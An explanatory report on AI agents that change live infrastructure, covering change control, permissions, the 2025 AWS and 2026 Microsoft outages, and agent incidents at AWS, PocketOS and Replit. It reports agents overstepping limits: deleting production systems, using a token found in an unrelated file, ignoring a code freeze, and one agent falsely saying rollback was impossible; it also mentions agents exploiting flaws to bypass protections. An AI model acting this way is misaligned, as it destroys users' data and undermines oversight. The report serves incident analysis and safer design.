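# AI systems that change production infrastructure on their own: policy limits, explanations and self-modification

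## How production infrastructure is changed and who approves it

Production infrastructure consists of the servers, networks, databases and settings that run a live service, as opposed to the test and staging copies. Engineers change it constantly. They add capacity, install security patches, adjust firewall rules and restart programs that have stopped responding. Traditionally, a person typed each command or at least started the script. Companies now give part of this work to operations agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that investigate faults and can run commands to change the infrastructure. Some of these changes are unattended, meaning no person approves the particular change before it takes effect.

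Changes are also a leading source of outages. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google deploys software, traces a majority of Google's incidents to new program versions or new configurations. According to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017), Google's reliability engineers now assume that every release may contain a bug. The usual procedure for changing production is based on the same assumption.

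### One change, from request to rollback

Suppose the database behind an online shop is short of memory, and an engineer files a request to increase it from 16 to 32 gigabytes. In many organisations, the engineer then edits the line that sets the memory in a text file, rather than logging in to the machine. The team describes all its servers, networks and databases in such files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform turns the edited files into a sequence of calls to the cloud provider that update the real system to match (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*).

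Before making a change, Terraform can print a plan that lists what it would create, alter or destroy. A second engineer reads the edit and the plan. Checking the new number is easier than finding out whether the provider can make the change on a running machine or must destroy the machine and build another, because a one-line edit can lead to either. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Yang and colleagues note, an engineer can attach a disk to a virtual machine while it runs, but switching the machine from the "standard" to the "spot" type destroys and recreates it. If a database were destroyed this way and nobody had saved a copy, the data would be lost.

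Once the reviewer approves, a deployment pipeline (a program that tests and installs approved changes) applies the edit. Careful teams change only part of the system first. Google calls this canarying, and defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. Suppose the shop runs several copies of its database, and the first copy to get the new setting answers 5% of requests. If the setting makes a fifth of those requests fail, the shop's overall error rate is 1%, compared with 20% if every copy had changed at once. The pipeline compares the changed copy with the others and, if their error rates diverge, pauses, restores the old setting or calls a person.

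Google describes several gaps in the method. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a memory setting that passes at four in the morning may fail at noon. A bad canary can also harm the machines it is compared with. A company with a single database can only compare it with the same database an hour earlier, which Google considers risky evidence.

Rollback means returning the system to its state before the change. Here the engineer restores the old line and the pipeline applies it, which returns the memory to 16 gigabytes. This does not fix the orders that failed in the meantime. Some changes, such as deleting data that has no backup, cannot be rolled back.

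### Change control and permissions

Change control is an organisation's procedure for recording, assessing, approving, testing and reversing such changes. A standard reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its entry on configuration changes, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, consider security and privacy when reviewing each proposal, document the decision and keep the records for a set period. According to NIST's commentary, on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* page, the reviewers may be a Change Advisory Board, a committee that approves or rejects proposals.

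Requiring approval serves partly to separate duties. If the author of a change cannot also approve it, a mistake goes through only if two people miss it, and fraud requires two people to collude. NIST extends the principle to record-keeping, saying that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. Open Security Architecture lists a stricter variant from the catalogue, dual authorisation, which requires two approvals for a change.

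Change control also provides traceability, the ability to establish later who changed what, when and with whose approval. Infrastructure as code supplies much of this automatically, because the file history records every edit and its author. The history misses changes made outside the files. If an engineer resizes the database in the provider's web portal, the files no longer match the infrastructure, a condition that Yang and colleagues call resource drift. The last purpose of change control is reversibility. Before approving a change, the reviewer should know whether and how the team can undo it.

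Separation of duties is probably the hardest of these controls to apply to an operations agent. If one agent writes the edit, checks the plan and starts the deployment, a wrong assumption can go uncaught at every step. A second agent built on the same model may well make the same assumption.

Permissions, by contrast, apply regardless of what the author of a change intended. A permission allows an account to perform one kind of operation on one kind of thing, such as reading a database's memory use, resizing the database or deleting it. A role is a bundle of permissions that fits a job. Least privilege is the rule that each account gets only the permissions its task needs. NIST applies this rule to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which covers AI agents too. The blast radius of a change is the set of systems and users it can harm if it goes wrong. An agent whose account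 can resize one database and delete nothing has a small blast radius.

Two of NIST's warnings matter more with agents. The first is that roles save administrators work but raise risk when they carry more access than the job requires. The second is that software running with higher privileges than the person who invokes it may indirectly give that person those privileges. For example, a trainee who isn't allowed to resize the production database may be able to have an agent with that permission do it.

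### Scripts, learned controllers and language-model agents

The simplest automation is a script, a fixed list of commands. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), a history of network operations written from inside Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes a script as encoding how to do something but not when or why. A control loop adds the "when". IBM promoted the idea in the early 2000s under the name autonomic computing, and *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) divided the loop into four steps that use a shared store of knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

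In the shop, the monitoring step collects memory readings and groups them into a situation that needs attention. The analysis step determines whether anything has to change. The planning step selects the commands, and the execution step carries them out through an interface that alters the system's state, which the slides of IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) call an effector. Then the loop reads the memory again. Kephart and Chess also sketched an upgrade of an accounting system. In their example, tests find faulty output minutes after installation, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic component traces the fault to one module and sends a ticket to a developer.

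Loops of this kind are common today. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how controllers in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, continuously bring the actual state back to the desired one. A loop with fixed rules acts at any hour, and an engineer can read in advance what it will do. But it covers only the situations its programmers foresaw. In other situations, Malik writes, rule-based systems fail silently or take the wrong action.

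A learned controller replaces some of the hand-written rules with a model fitted to past data. Kephart and Chess pointed out that a large database system may have hundreds of adjustable parameters that few people know how to tune. A model can estimate how such settings interact, and it can respond to a partial match, whereas a rule's condition is either true or false. Zhao and colleagues cite Narya, which predicts trouble in virtual machines and chooses preventive actions from a limited set. Like Narya, a learned controller typically uses the inputs its designers chose and picks from the outputs they gave it, but engineers can no longer find the reasons for its choices in a list of rules.

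A language-model operations agent can read material that nobody prepared for it, such as error messages, provider documentation and a colleague's notes on an earlier fault, and it can write new commands. Zhao and colleagues see the essential difference, however, in the agent's ability to choose what to examine next based on what it has just found. Their example is a payment service whose new release never clears a cache. Memory fills, payments slow down, the checkout retries them, and the retries slow everything further. A restart helps for a while, and a rule that adds memory at a threshold presumably would too. An agent can query the record of recent deployments, find the release and propose rolling it back, which would remove the cause.

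The four steps of IBM's loop remain, but a language model now does much of the analysis and planning, which makes the loop less predictable. Zhao and colleagues stress that neither a coherent explanation nor a command that runs shows that the diagnosis is correct or the remedy safe. They would give agents separate, defined tools for reading, testing and writing instead of an unrestricted command line.

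### Why organisations want unattended action

The argument is older than language models. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, IBM's overview of its programme, Ganek and Corbi (2003) attributed about 40% of computer outages to operator error, which they blamed on the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds. They also quoted an industry executive's rule of thumb that every dollar spent on storage leads to nine dollars spent on managing it. IBM had a commercial interest in automation, and a count of human errors does not show how many an automated operator would have avoided or added. In a survey that Ganek and Corbi cite, the most common causes of system outages included both a lack of automated processes and inadequate change control.

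The growth of networks has since strengthened the case for letting systems act without human approval. By Malik's own figures, a network of more than 12 million devices had roughly 3,000 incidents a day, about two a minute, and common faults took 10.2 hours on average to resolve. At that rate, waiting for a human decision becomes a large part of the repair time. Malik finds that for familiar faults, AI advice with human approval is slower than plain rules. He also reports that engineers begin to ignore the advice when they get too much of it.

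Yang and colleagues focus on cloud customers, whose engineers repeatedly read documentation, debug failures and check compliance with policy, and must learn each provider's system separately. They consider this work well suited to agents because it is structured and repetitive, its results are easier to check than those of general programming, and cloud providers already offer programmable interfaces and extensive documentation.

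Their own trial was small, with four prototypes that each used a different interface to manage virtual machines in Azure. The command-line prototype succeeded in every trial at creating machines, in 1.6 steps on average, while the one that clicked through the web portal succeeded a third of the time and needed 46 steps. Changes to existing machines went worse, with no prototype above 67%. The Terraform agent managed only 33% because the model could not take in the full record of the cloud's state, but it did best at switching a machine from standard to spot, where Terraform itself deletes and rebuilds the machine. The other three failed at that task while trying to save an image of the old machine, which any recovery would need. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the success rates are out of date.

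The guardrails in the same paper have held up better, though Yang and colleagues offer them as a research agenda, not as tested designs. An agent would first try its approach in a sandbox, then write out its intended actions as a symbolic program. Software would check that program against formal security and legal policies, similar to what engineers call policy as code. The agent would have limited access privileges and leave an audit trail, which would also be the starting point for rollback. If the agent got stuck or the stakes were high, a person would take back control, and the ordinary human interfaces would stay available throughout.

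### How much a person decides

Kephart and Chess expected automation to collect information at first, then advise, and later, as trust grew, make and carry out lower-level decisions. Later authors have divided this progression into levels in different ways. The table shows four levels alongside two published scales.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Zhao and colleagues | Ganek and Corbi |
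|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Investigates and recommends | Choose the change and carry it out | L1, L2 | Predictive |
| Acts after approval | Prepares a change and executes it once a person agrees | Approve each change | L3 | No separate level |
| Acts and reports | Executes kinds of change that people allowed in advance | Set policy, review exceptions | L4 | Adaptive, autonomic |
| Acts and may change its own rules | Also alters its own memory, instructions, tools, code or model weights | Varies with who controls the alterations | None | None |

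Someone has therefore still approved an unattended change, but only as part of a class of changes, in advance and without being able to see the particular case. Zhao and colleagues would restrict such standing approval to reversible actions and add canaries, checks on the result and a kill switch. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) also makes the point that obligations grow with authority. It says that as autonomy increases, more of the engineering goes into evidence, permissions, rollback and audit, and less into the quality of the answer.

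A system's level of autonomy depends on what it is permitted to do, which can be much less than what it is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can run a whole repair workflow, but whose owners still have a supervisor approve consequential steps. The owners worry about the backfill job, which fills gaps in stored data and can corrupt other data downstream. The same passage describes the agent's repairs as reversible, but silent corruption is reversible only if somebody notices it in time.

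Most research systems are low on the scale. Of 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised, six investigated with read-only access and two could make changes. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in production. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) similarly describes agents in software release pipelines as working within approval structures that people govern. The audit excluded claims based only on marketing, so it is a poor guide to how much authority customers give commercial agents such as those from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

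Neither published scale includes the bottom row of the table, although the idea appeared early. Kephart and Chess wanted systems that experiment with their own parameters and install their own upgrades. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent save each successful workflow in memory and reuse it, which is a modest form of self-modification. Zhao and colleagues caution that a stored procedure can become unsafe when the infrastructure around it changes. Malik recommends adjusting safety limits according to the system's demonstrated performance. This is ordinary change control when an engineer makes the adjustments, but a system that makes them itself has begun to write its own policy.

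Three questions follow for any case in which a machine has changed a live system:

- What limited the action? The answer may be a permission, a policy check, a person's approval or a canary, and sometimes it is nothing.
- What record explains it? A full decision record holds the inputs, the system's version, the policy result, any approval, the action and the outcome. European and US rules on automated systems bear on this question too.
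- Could the system alter itself? If it could, the version that an engineer tested and approved may not be the version that acted.

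## The AWS outage of October 2025: automation that failed without AI

Companies let fixed-rule programs change production unattended long before language models could, and those programs cause outages too. One brought down much of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as the most popular AWS region (a region is a group of data centres serving one area). It lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until 2:20 p.m. the next day. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), it interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

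AWS has committed to publishing an account of its largest failures. The mechanism below comes from its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), which is detailed but is the company's account of its own fault.

### How two copies of a program deleted a working address

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and that many other AWS services use internally. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the system that translates names into numerical network addresses. These addresses belong to load balancers, which spread requests across servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails, which is too many edits for people to approve each one by hand.

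AWS split the work between two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan listing which of them should serve each endpoint (an address where customers reach the service) and the share of traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Each update takes effect completely or not at all, even if two copies try to change the same endpoint at once, so the endpoint gets a complete plan but not necessarily the newest one. To avoid applying an old plan, each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

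The failure is easier to follow with invented plan numbers:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force. It is, so A begins updating endpoints, but unusual delays force it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
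4. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and writes plan 100 over plan 150. Its check is out of date by now, and it does not check again.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because of its age. Every network address for the endpoint disappears with it.

This was a race condition, a fault that occurs only when the steps of two processes happen to run in a particular order. Each rule was sensible by itself. The clean-up removed an obsolete plan, as intended, but that plan was now in use.

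The automation could not repair the empty record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. Running three copies of the Enactor did not help, since all of them depended on the same state.

Engineers identified the DNS records as the cause at 12:38, 50 minutes into the outage. By 1:15, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as outdated copies of the record expired.

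### Why the outage lasted another twelve hours

The automation that manages EC2, AWS's virtual machines, failed next. A program there holds a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Leases had been expiring since 11:48. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several fixes failed, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. The program had all its leases again by 5:28.

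New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The system that checks the health of AWS's network load balancers put some of these machines into service before their settings arrived. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing, so the automation kept removing healthy equipment and returning it. The extra load slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36, engineers disabled it, and the connection errors stopped.

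| Service | Disruption, Pacific time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | New connections failed |
| EC2 | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | New machines failed to start or lacked a network connection; running machines continued |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Connection errors for some customers |
| Lambda (runs customers' code on demand) | 11:51 pm to 2:15 pm | Errors and delays |
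| Connect (call centres) | 11:56 pm to 1:20 pm | Failed calls, busy tones, silence on the line |
| Redshift (data analysis) | 11:47 pm to 4:05 am on 21 October | Some clusters unavailable while awaiting replacement machines |

Customers could not open support cases either. The support centre moved to another region as designed, and a fixed rule let it bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system returned invalid data, which the rule did not cover, so the support centre locked out legitimate users.

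Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which contains the damage even if the health checks are wrong.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for almost a day. Kehoe (2026) writes in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* that Downdetector, the outage tracker his employer runs, received more than 7.7 million user reports in 60 hours, the most for any outage since the AWS one. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, and Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email.

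Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a latent Windows defect on the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect occurred only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, and it came with a July fix for an earlier problem. Microsoft says in the preliminary report, as quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, that it deployed the fix gradually over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months. Its load tests had used older, weaker machines, on which the defect was less likely to appear. The gradual deployment also missed the defect, which is the gap in canarying that Google warns about.

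Three factors strained the gateway that Exchange Online uses. At 01:07 UTC, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), an automated system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto that gateway. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, which Microsoft first attributed to an unrelated issue the day before and then, in its final report, to planned maintenance. North American traffic later reached its daily peak, and the outage began at 16:20 UTC.

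As servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to the remaining servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to the preliminary report, although El Cronista applies the figure only to North America. With 80% of servers down and total traffic unchanged, each remaining server would have faced five times its normal load. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them.

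Automated health checks were part of the problem here too. Hindustan Times' *Failed health check, elevated load, server restart* describes how servers that failed the checks dropped out of service, which put more strain on the others. Microsoft tested a configuration change to stop this, then reported that its changes were "not taking as expected". A different health check let some servers return, but these tended to fail again as soon as they received traffic.

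Engineers took three hours to establish that missing servers, not extra users, explained the load, and about eight to find that competing processes on the servers were blocking connections. In iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible, explains that the usual tools could not quickly roll back a change made months earlier, and that automated recovery was not built for such a broad failure. Engineers wrote an update that restored the old code. Each server then had to leave service, restart, take the update, restart again and rejoin. Engineers also disabled some of the automatic traffic redirection. According to the summary in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft says the impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November. The total duration was 23 hours and 50 minutes.

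Microsoft's statement of 13 November, reproduced in ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026), calls the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". Some commentators asked a separate question, whether AI had written the faulty code. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* cites chief executive Satya Nadella's claim that AI wrote as much as 30% of the company's code, but offers no evidence about this fix.

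### Fixed automation as the baseline

Both outages involved unattended changes. An AI agent's failure, such as the December 2025 incident at AWS, should therefore be compared with failures like these rather than with perfect operation.

Because the automation followed readable rules, AWS's engineers could reconstruct the order of events after the outage, name the check that had gone stale and plan a specific repair. The rules had been less help before the outage, since none of the engineers noticed the flaw while the system was running. It is harder to know that a repair to a language-model agent has worked, because the agent may respond differently to the same situation on another day.

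An agent asked to confirm that DynamoDB was still reachable after the clean-up would probably have noticed that the main endpoint had no addresses. A one-line rule rejecting any empty record for that endpoint would probably have caught this too, provided the rule also covered deletions. The underlying fault, acting on an outdated check, is likely to be worse with agents because an agent may read the state of a system and reason for several minutes before issuing a command, while other agents or engineers change the same system. A human approval can become outdated in the same way.

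A related risk arises when a failed service returns. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article on the Microsoft outage, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital's purchasing agent that sends an order just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent orders again when it reconnects. Ordinary software makes this mistake too, and programmers have known for decades how to prevent it by giving each order an identifier that the supplier's system recognises.

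Two outages cannot show which kind of automation is safer, because that depends on each kind's failure rate per change. AWS's summary does not give the number of successful DNS updates, which must be very large. The error rates measured for AI agents on test problems are not failure rates per production change.

### Should an agent respond first?

Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, argues that agents can now do most of the work of on-call engineers, the staff who answer alarms at any hour. He wants an agent to investigate every alarm, fix what it can and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected. Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, quotes and disputes Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries about those they try to resolve and can't.

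Hochstein starts from Ashby's Law, a principle of control theory that the more states a controller has to handle, the more complex it must be. An agent's complexity lets it deal with faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also makes the combined system harder to understand. Hochstein holds that unexpected behaviour of complex control systems contributes to the worst failures. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and OpenAI agents that used unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish their task. He expects that better models will not help, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more human. He predicts an incident in which an agent's repairs make matters worse before any person gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault and the agent's changes together, possibly while the agent is still making more.

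The two outages support much of the general argument. AWS ran several Enactors for resilience, and the race could not have happened with only one. Microsoft's second gateway and its traffic redirection were also meant to keep services up, but they helped to overload the servers. At both companies, engineers had to switch off protective automation before they could restore service. Neither outage is the incident Hochstein predicts, because no agent took part. People also tried repairs that failed, for hours in Microsoft's case, so this problem is not unique to agents.

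Tane's best evidence in these cases is how long diagnosis took. An agent that compared server counts with traffic might have found within minutes what took Microsoft's engineers three hours to establish. That supports giving agents read access at the start of an incident. Write access is harder to justify from either outage. Restarting an unresponsive server is the obvious first remedy, but Microsoft's restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, and an agent with standing permission to restart them could have kept doing so for hours.

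Under Tane's rule, both outages were new enough to require a person. The disagreement is about whether an agent can recognise such a case before it acts, and neither outage can settle that. The outages also don't test his claim about routine alarms, which make up most on-call work and rarely lead to a public report.

Somebody must be able to stop the automation during a failure, no matter who responds first. Eurasia Review warns that an agent and its override may depend on the same identity service. During the first hour and a half of the AWS outage, many customers in the Northern Virginia region could not sign in to the web console they use to control their systems. A customer who relied on that console to halt an agent might have had to wait until 1:25 a.m.

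## Two AI agents that deleted live systems: AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS

In mid-December 2025, two months after the DynamoDB outage, AWS had a much smaller failure that involved an AI agent. In April 2026, another agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Both agents were coding tools, which companies buy mainly to write software. These tools can also run commands, and with the right credentials they can change production as an operations agent does. In each case, the agent reportedly chose deletion to fix another problem.

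### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS customers use Cost Explorer to look up their spending. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that Cost Explorer failed for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

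Engineers who use infrastructure as code often delete a test copy and build a new one, but doing this is dangerous when customers are using the copy. Amazon has an internal postmortem of the incident, but neither side has said publicly what Kiro was trying to fix or why rebuilding took so long.

According to the employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not required a second person's approval, which Amazon's procedures normally call for. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

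Amazon disputed the report in a public post a day later. The table compares the two accounts, including what Amazon told the newspaper before publication.

| Point | Employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Reach | One system that customers use | Cost Explorer only, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error: a misconfigured role |
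| Approval | No second approver | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Other incidents | An earlier one, involving Amazon Q Developer | Two statements that are hard to reconcile |

The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny in its post that Kiro was running or that it deleted the environment, and it told Rosner-Uddin it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places the failure in one mainland China region and dates it to around 15 December.

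Amazon's explanation of the approval combines two separate controls, the role's permissions and the authorisation request. An overly broad role explains why the deletion succeeded, but not why nobody refused to authorise it. Either somebody approved the deletion, or Kiro was running without asking for authorisation. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the second.

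Amazon's statements about the other incident are harder to reconcile. The post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet Rosner-Uddin quotes the company as saying, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and reports that Amazon said the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true on a narrow reading, for example if the second incident hit an internal system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS, but Amazon has not offered that explanation. Three employees said the earlier incident involved Amazon Q Developer, the assistant that Amazon's engineers used before Kiro.

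Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. A second engineer who read "delete and recreate the environment" beside the name of a live service would probably have asked why. Amazon mentions many other safeguards but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether its agents still inherit all of an engineer's permissions.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Much more is public about PocketOS, because its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account while the data was still missing. The company hosted its database with Railway, a cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

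1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match what the system expected.
2. Without being asked, it decided to solve this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
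4. It sent Railway one request, which contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The token was valid, so Railway's API deleted the volume immediately.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups with it, and they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds, too short for anyone to notice it and step in.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up in the previous three months had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system still billed them.

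### When it happened and how much data came back

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane writes that it happened the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and he refers to a "Friday afternoon". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Other published dates are mistaken or refer to something else. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) has "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, the day Crane posted. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), also dates the incident to 25 April.

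Early reports also overstated the loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Thirty hours is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, but Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

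It did so on Sunday 26 April. Crane announced the recovery himself, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has "all their data" back. No outsider has checked, but Crane and Railway had been in open dispute and now agree that the data was recovered, so a large permanent loss is unlikely.

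Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. That was about two days after the deletion, although Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of it. The technical recovery seems to have been quick, and most of the delay was in reaching the right person.

It is less clear what happened to the backups. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen, and that Railway separately keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not specify which copy the team used. This made little difference to the customer that weekend, because he could neither see nor restore the backups when he needed to reopen on Saturday morning.

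### What Crane and Railway dispute

Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be restricted, so every token is "effectively root" and can do anything. Abdelwahab disagrees. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a customer can limit a project token to a single environment. Outside applications can also sign in with permissions that the user grants one by one. Crane's token was an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

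Crane was therefore wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, but Railway's answer doesn't fully address his complaint. The three token types differ in how many projects they reach, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what a token can do inside a project. Crane presumably needed to manage domains for the live product, and a token confined to his production environment could apparently still have deleted the production volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion.

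The two sides agree that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command through the API took effect at once. Railway knew of this difference before April 24. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a volume deleted on April 13, an employee tells another customer that an API deletion is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. The employee quotes documentation that says so.

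Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would now also wait 48 hours, and attributed the change to the agent's deletion of a production database. Until then, the delay had applied when people deleted things by clicking buttons, but not when programs did so through the API. That may have seemed reasonable when the programs were scripts that an engineer had written and tested, but an agent composes its requests as it goes.

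Crane also criticized Railway's connection service for AI tools, which the company was promoting that same week, arguing that it relied on the same permissions. Abdelwahab describes the service as the safer route because it uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, and the safer route does not protect a customer whose agent finds a token for the less safe route.

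### The agent's written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted two of its instructions and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given." One instruction was a profane order never to guess. The other banned destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program that records the history of code files, unless the user asks for them.

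Crane treats the text as an admission "on the record". On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter objected that a language model was only putting together a pleasing answer to an accusing question. Whether or not the text is evidence of what caused the deletion, parts of it can be compared with the other facts. The assumption about staging fits the agent's task. The quoted ban covers git commands, and the agent extended it to database volumes, so the original instruction was narrower than the confession implies. The confession, as Crane reproduces it, also leaves out the search for a token in an unrelated file, a step the deletion required.

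### Replit, July 2025

In the best-known earlier case, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools. He declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. Lemkin reported on X that the agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

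In most software teams, the deployment pipeline enforces a code freeze by rejecting new changes until somebody lifts the freeze, so an engineer who forgets about it gets an error message. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

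### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction to a model is text that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, so the model can still produce a forbidden command. An enforced limit is a check in another program, such as a cloud provider's permission system, that refuses the command. The check works even if the model misinterprets the rule or loses track of it. Crane likewise wrote that system prompts (the standing instructions a vendor gives a model) are "advisory, not enforcing".

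Some safeguards are hard to classify. Kiro's own code presumably enforces its requests for authorisation, but these protect production only if somebody reads them and is prepared to refuse. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that would alter or destroy production, but nothing stopped the agent from deleting the volume with an ordinary command that sends a web request. A filter would have had to recognise from the text of that request that it would destroy a disk at another company. Crane does not say which of Cursor's guardrails he had switched on. Tom's Hardware found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

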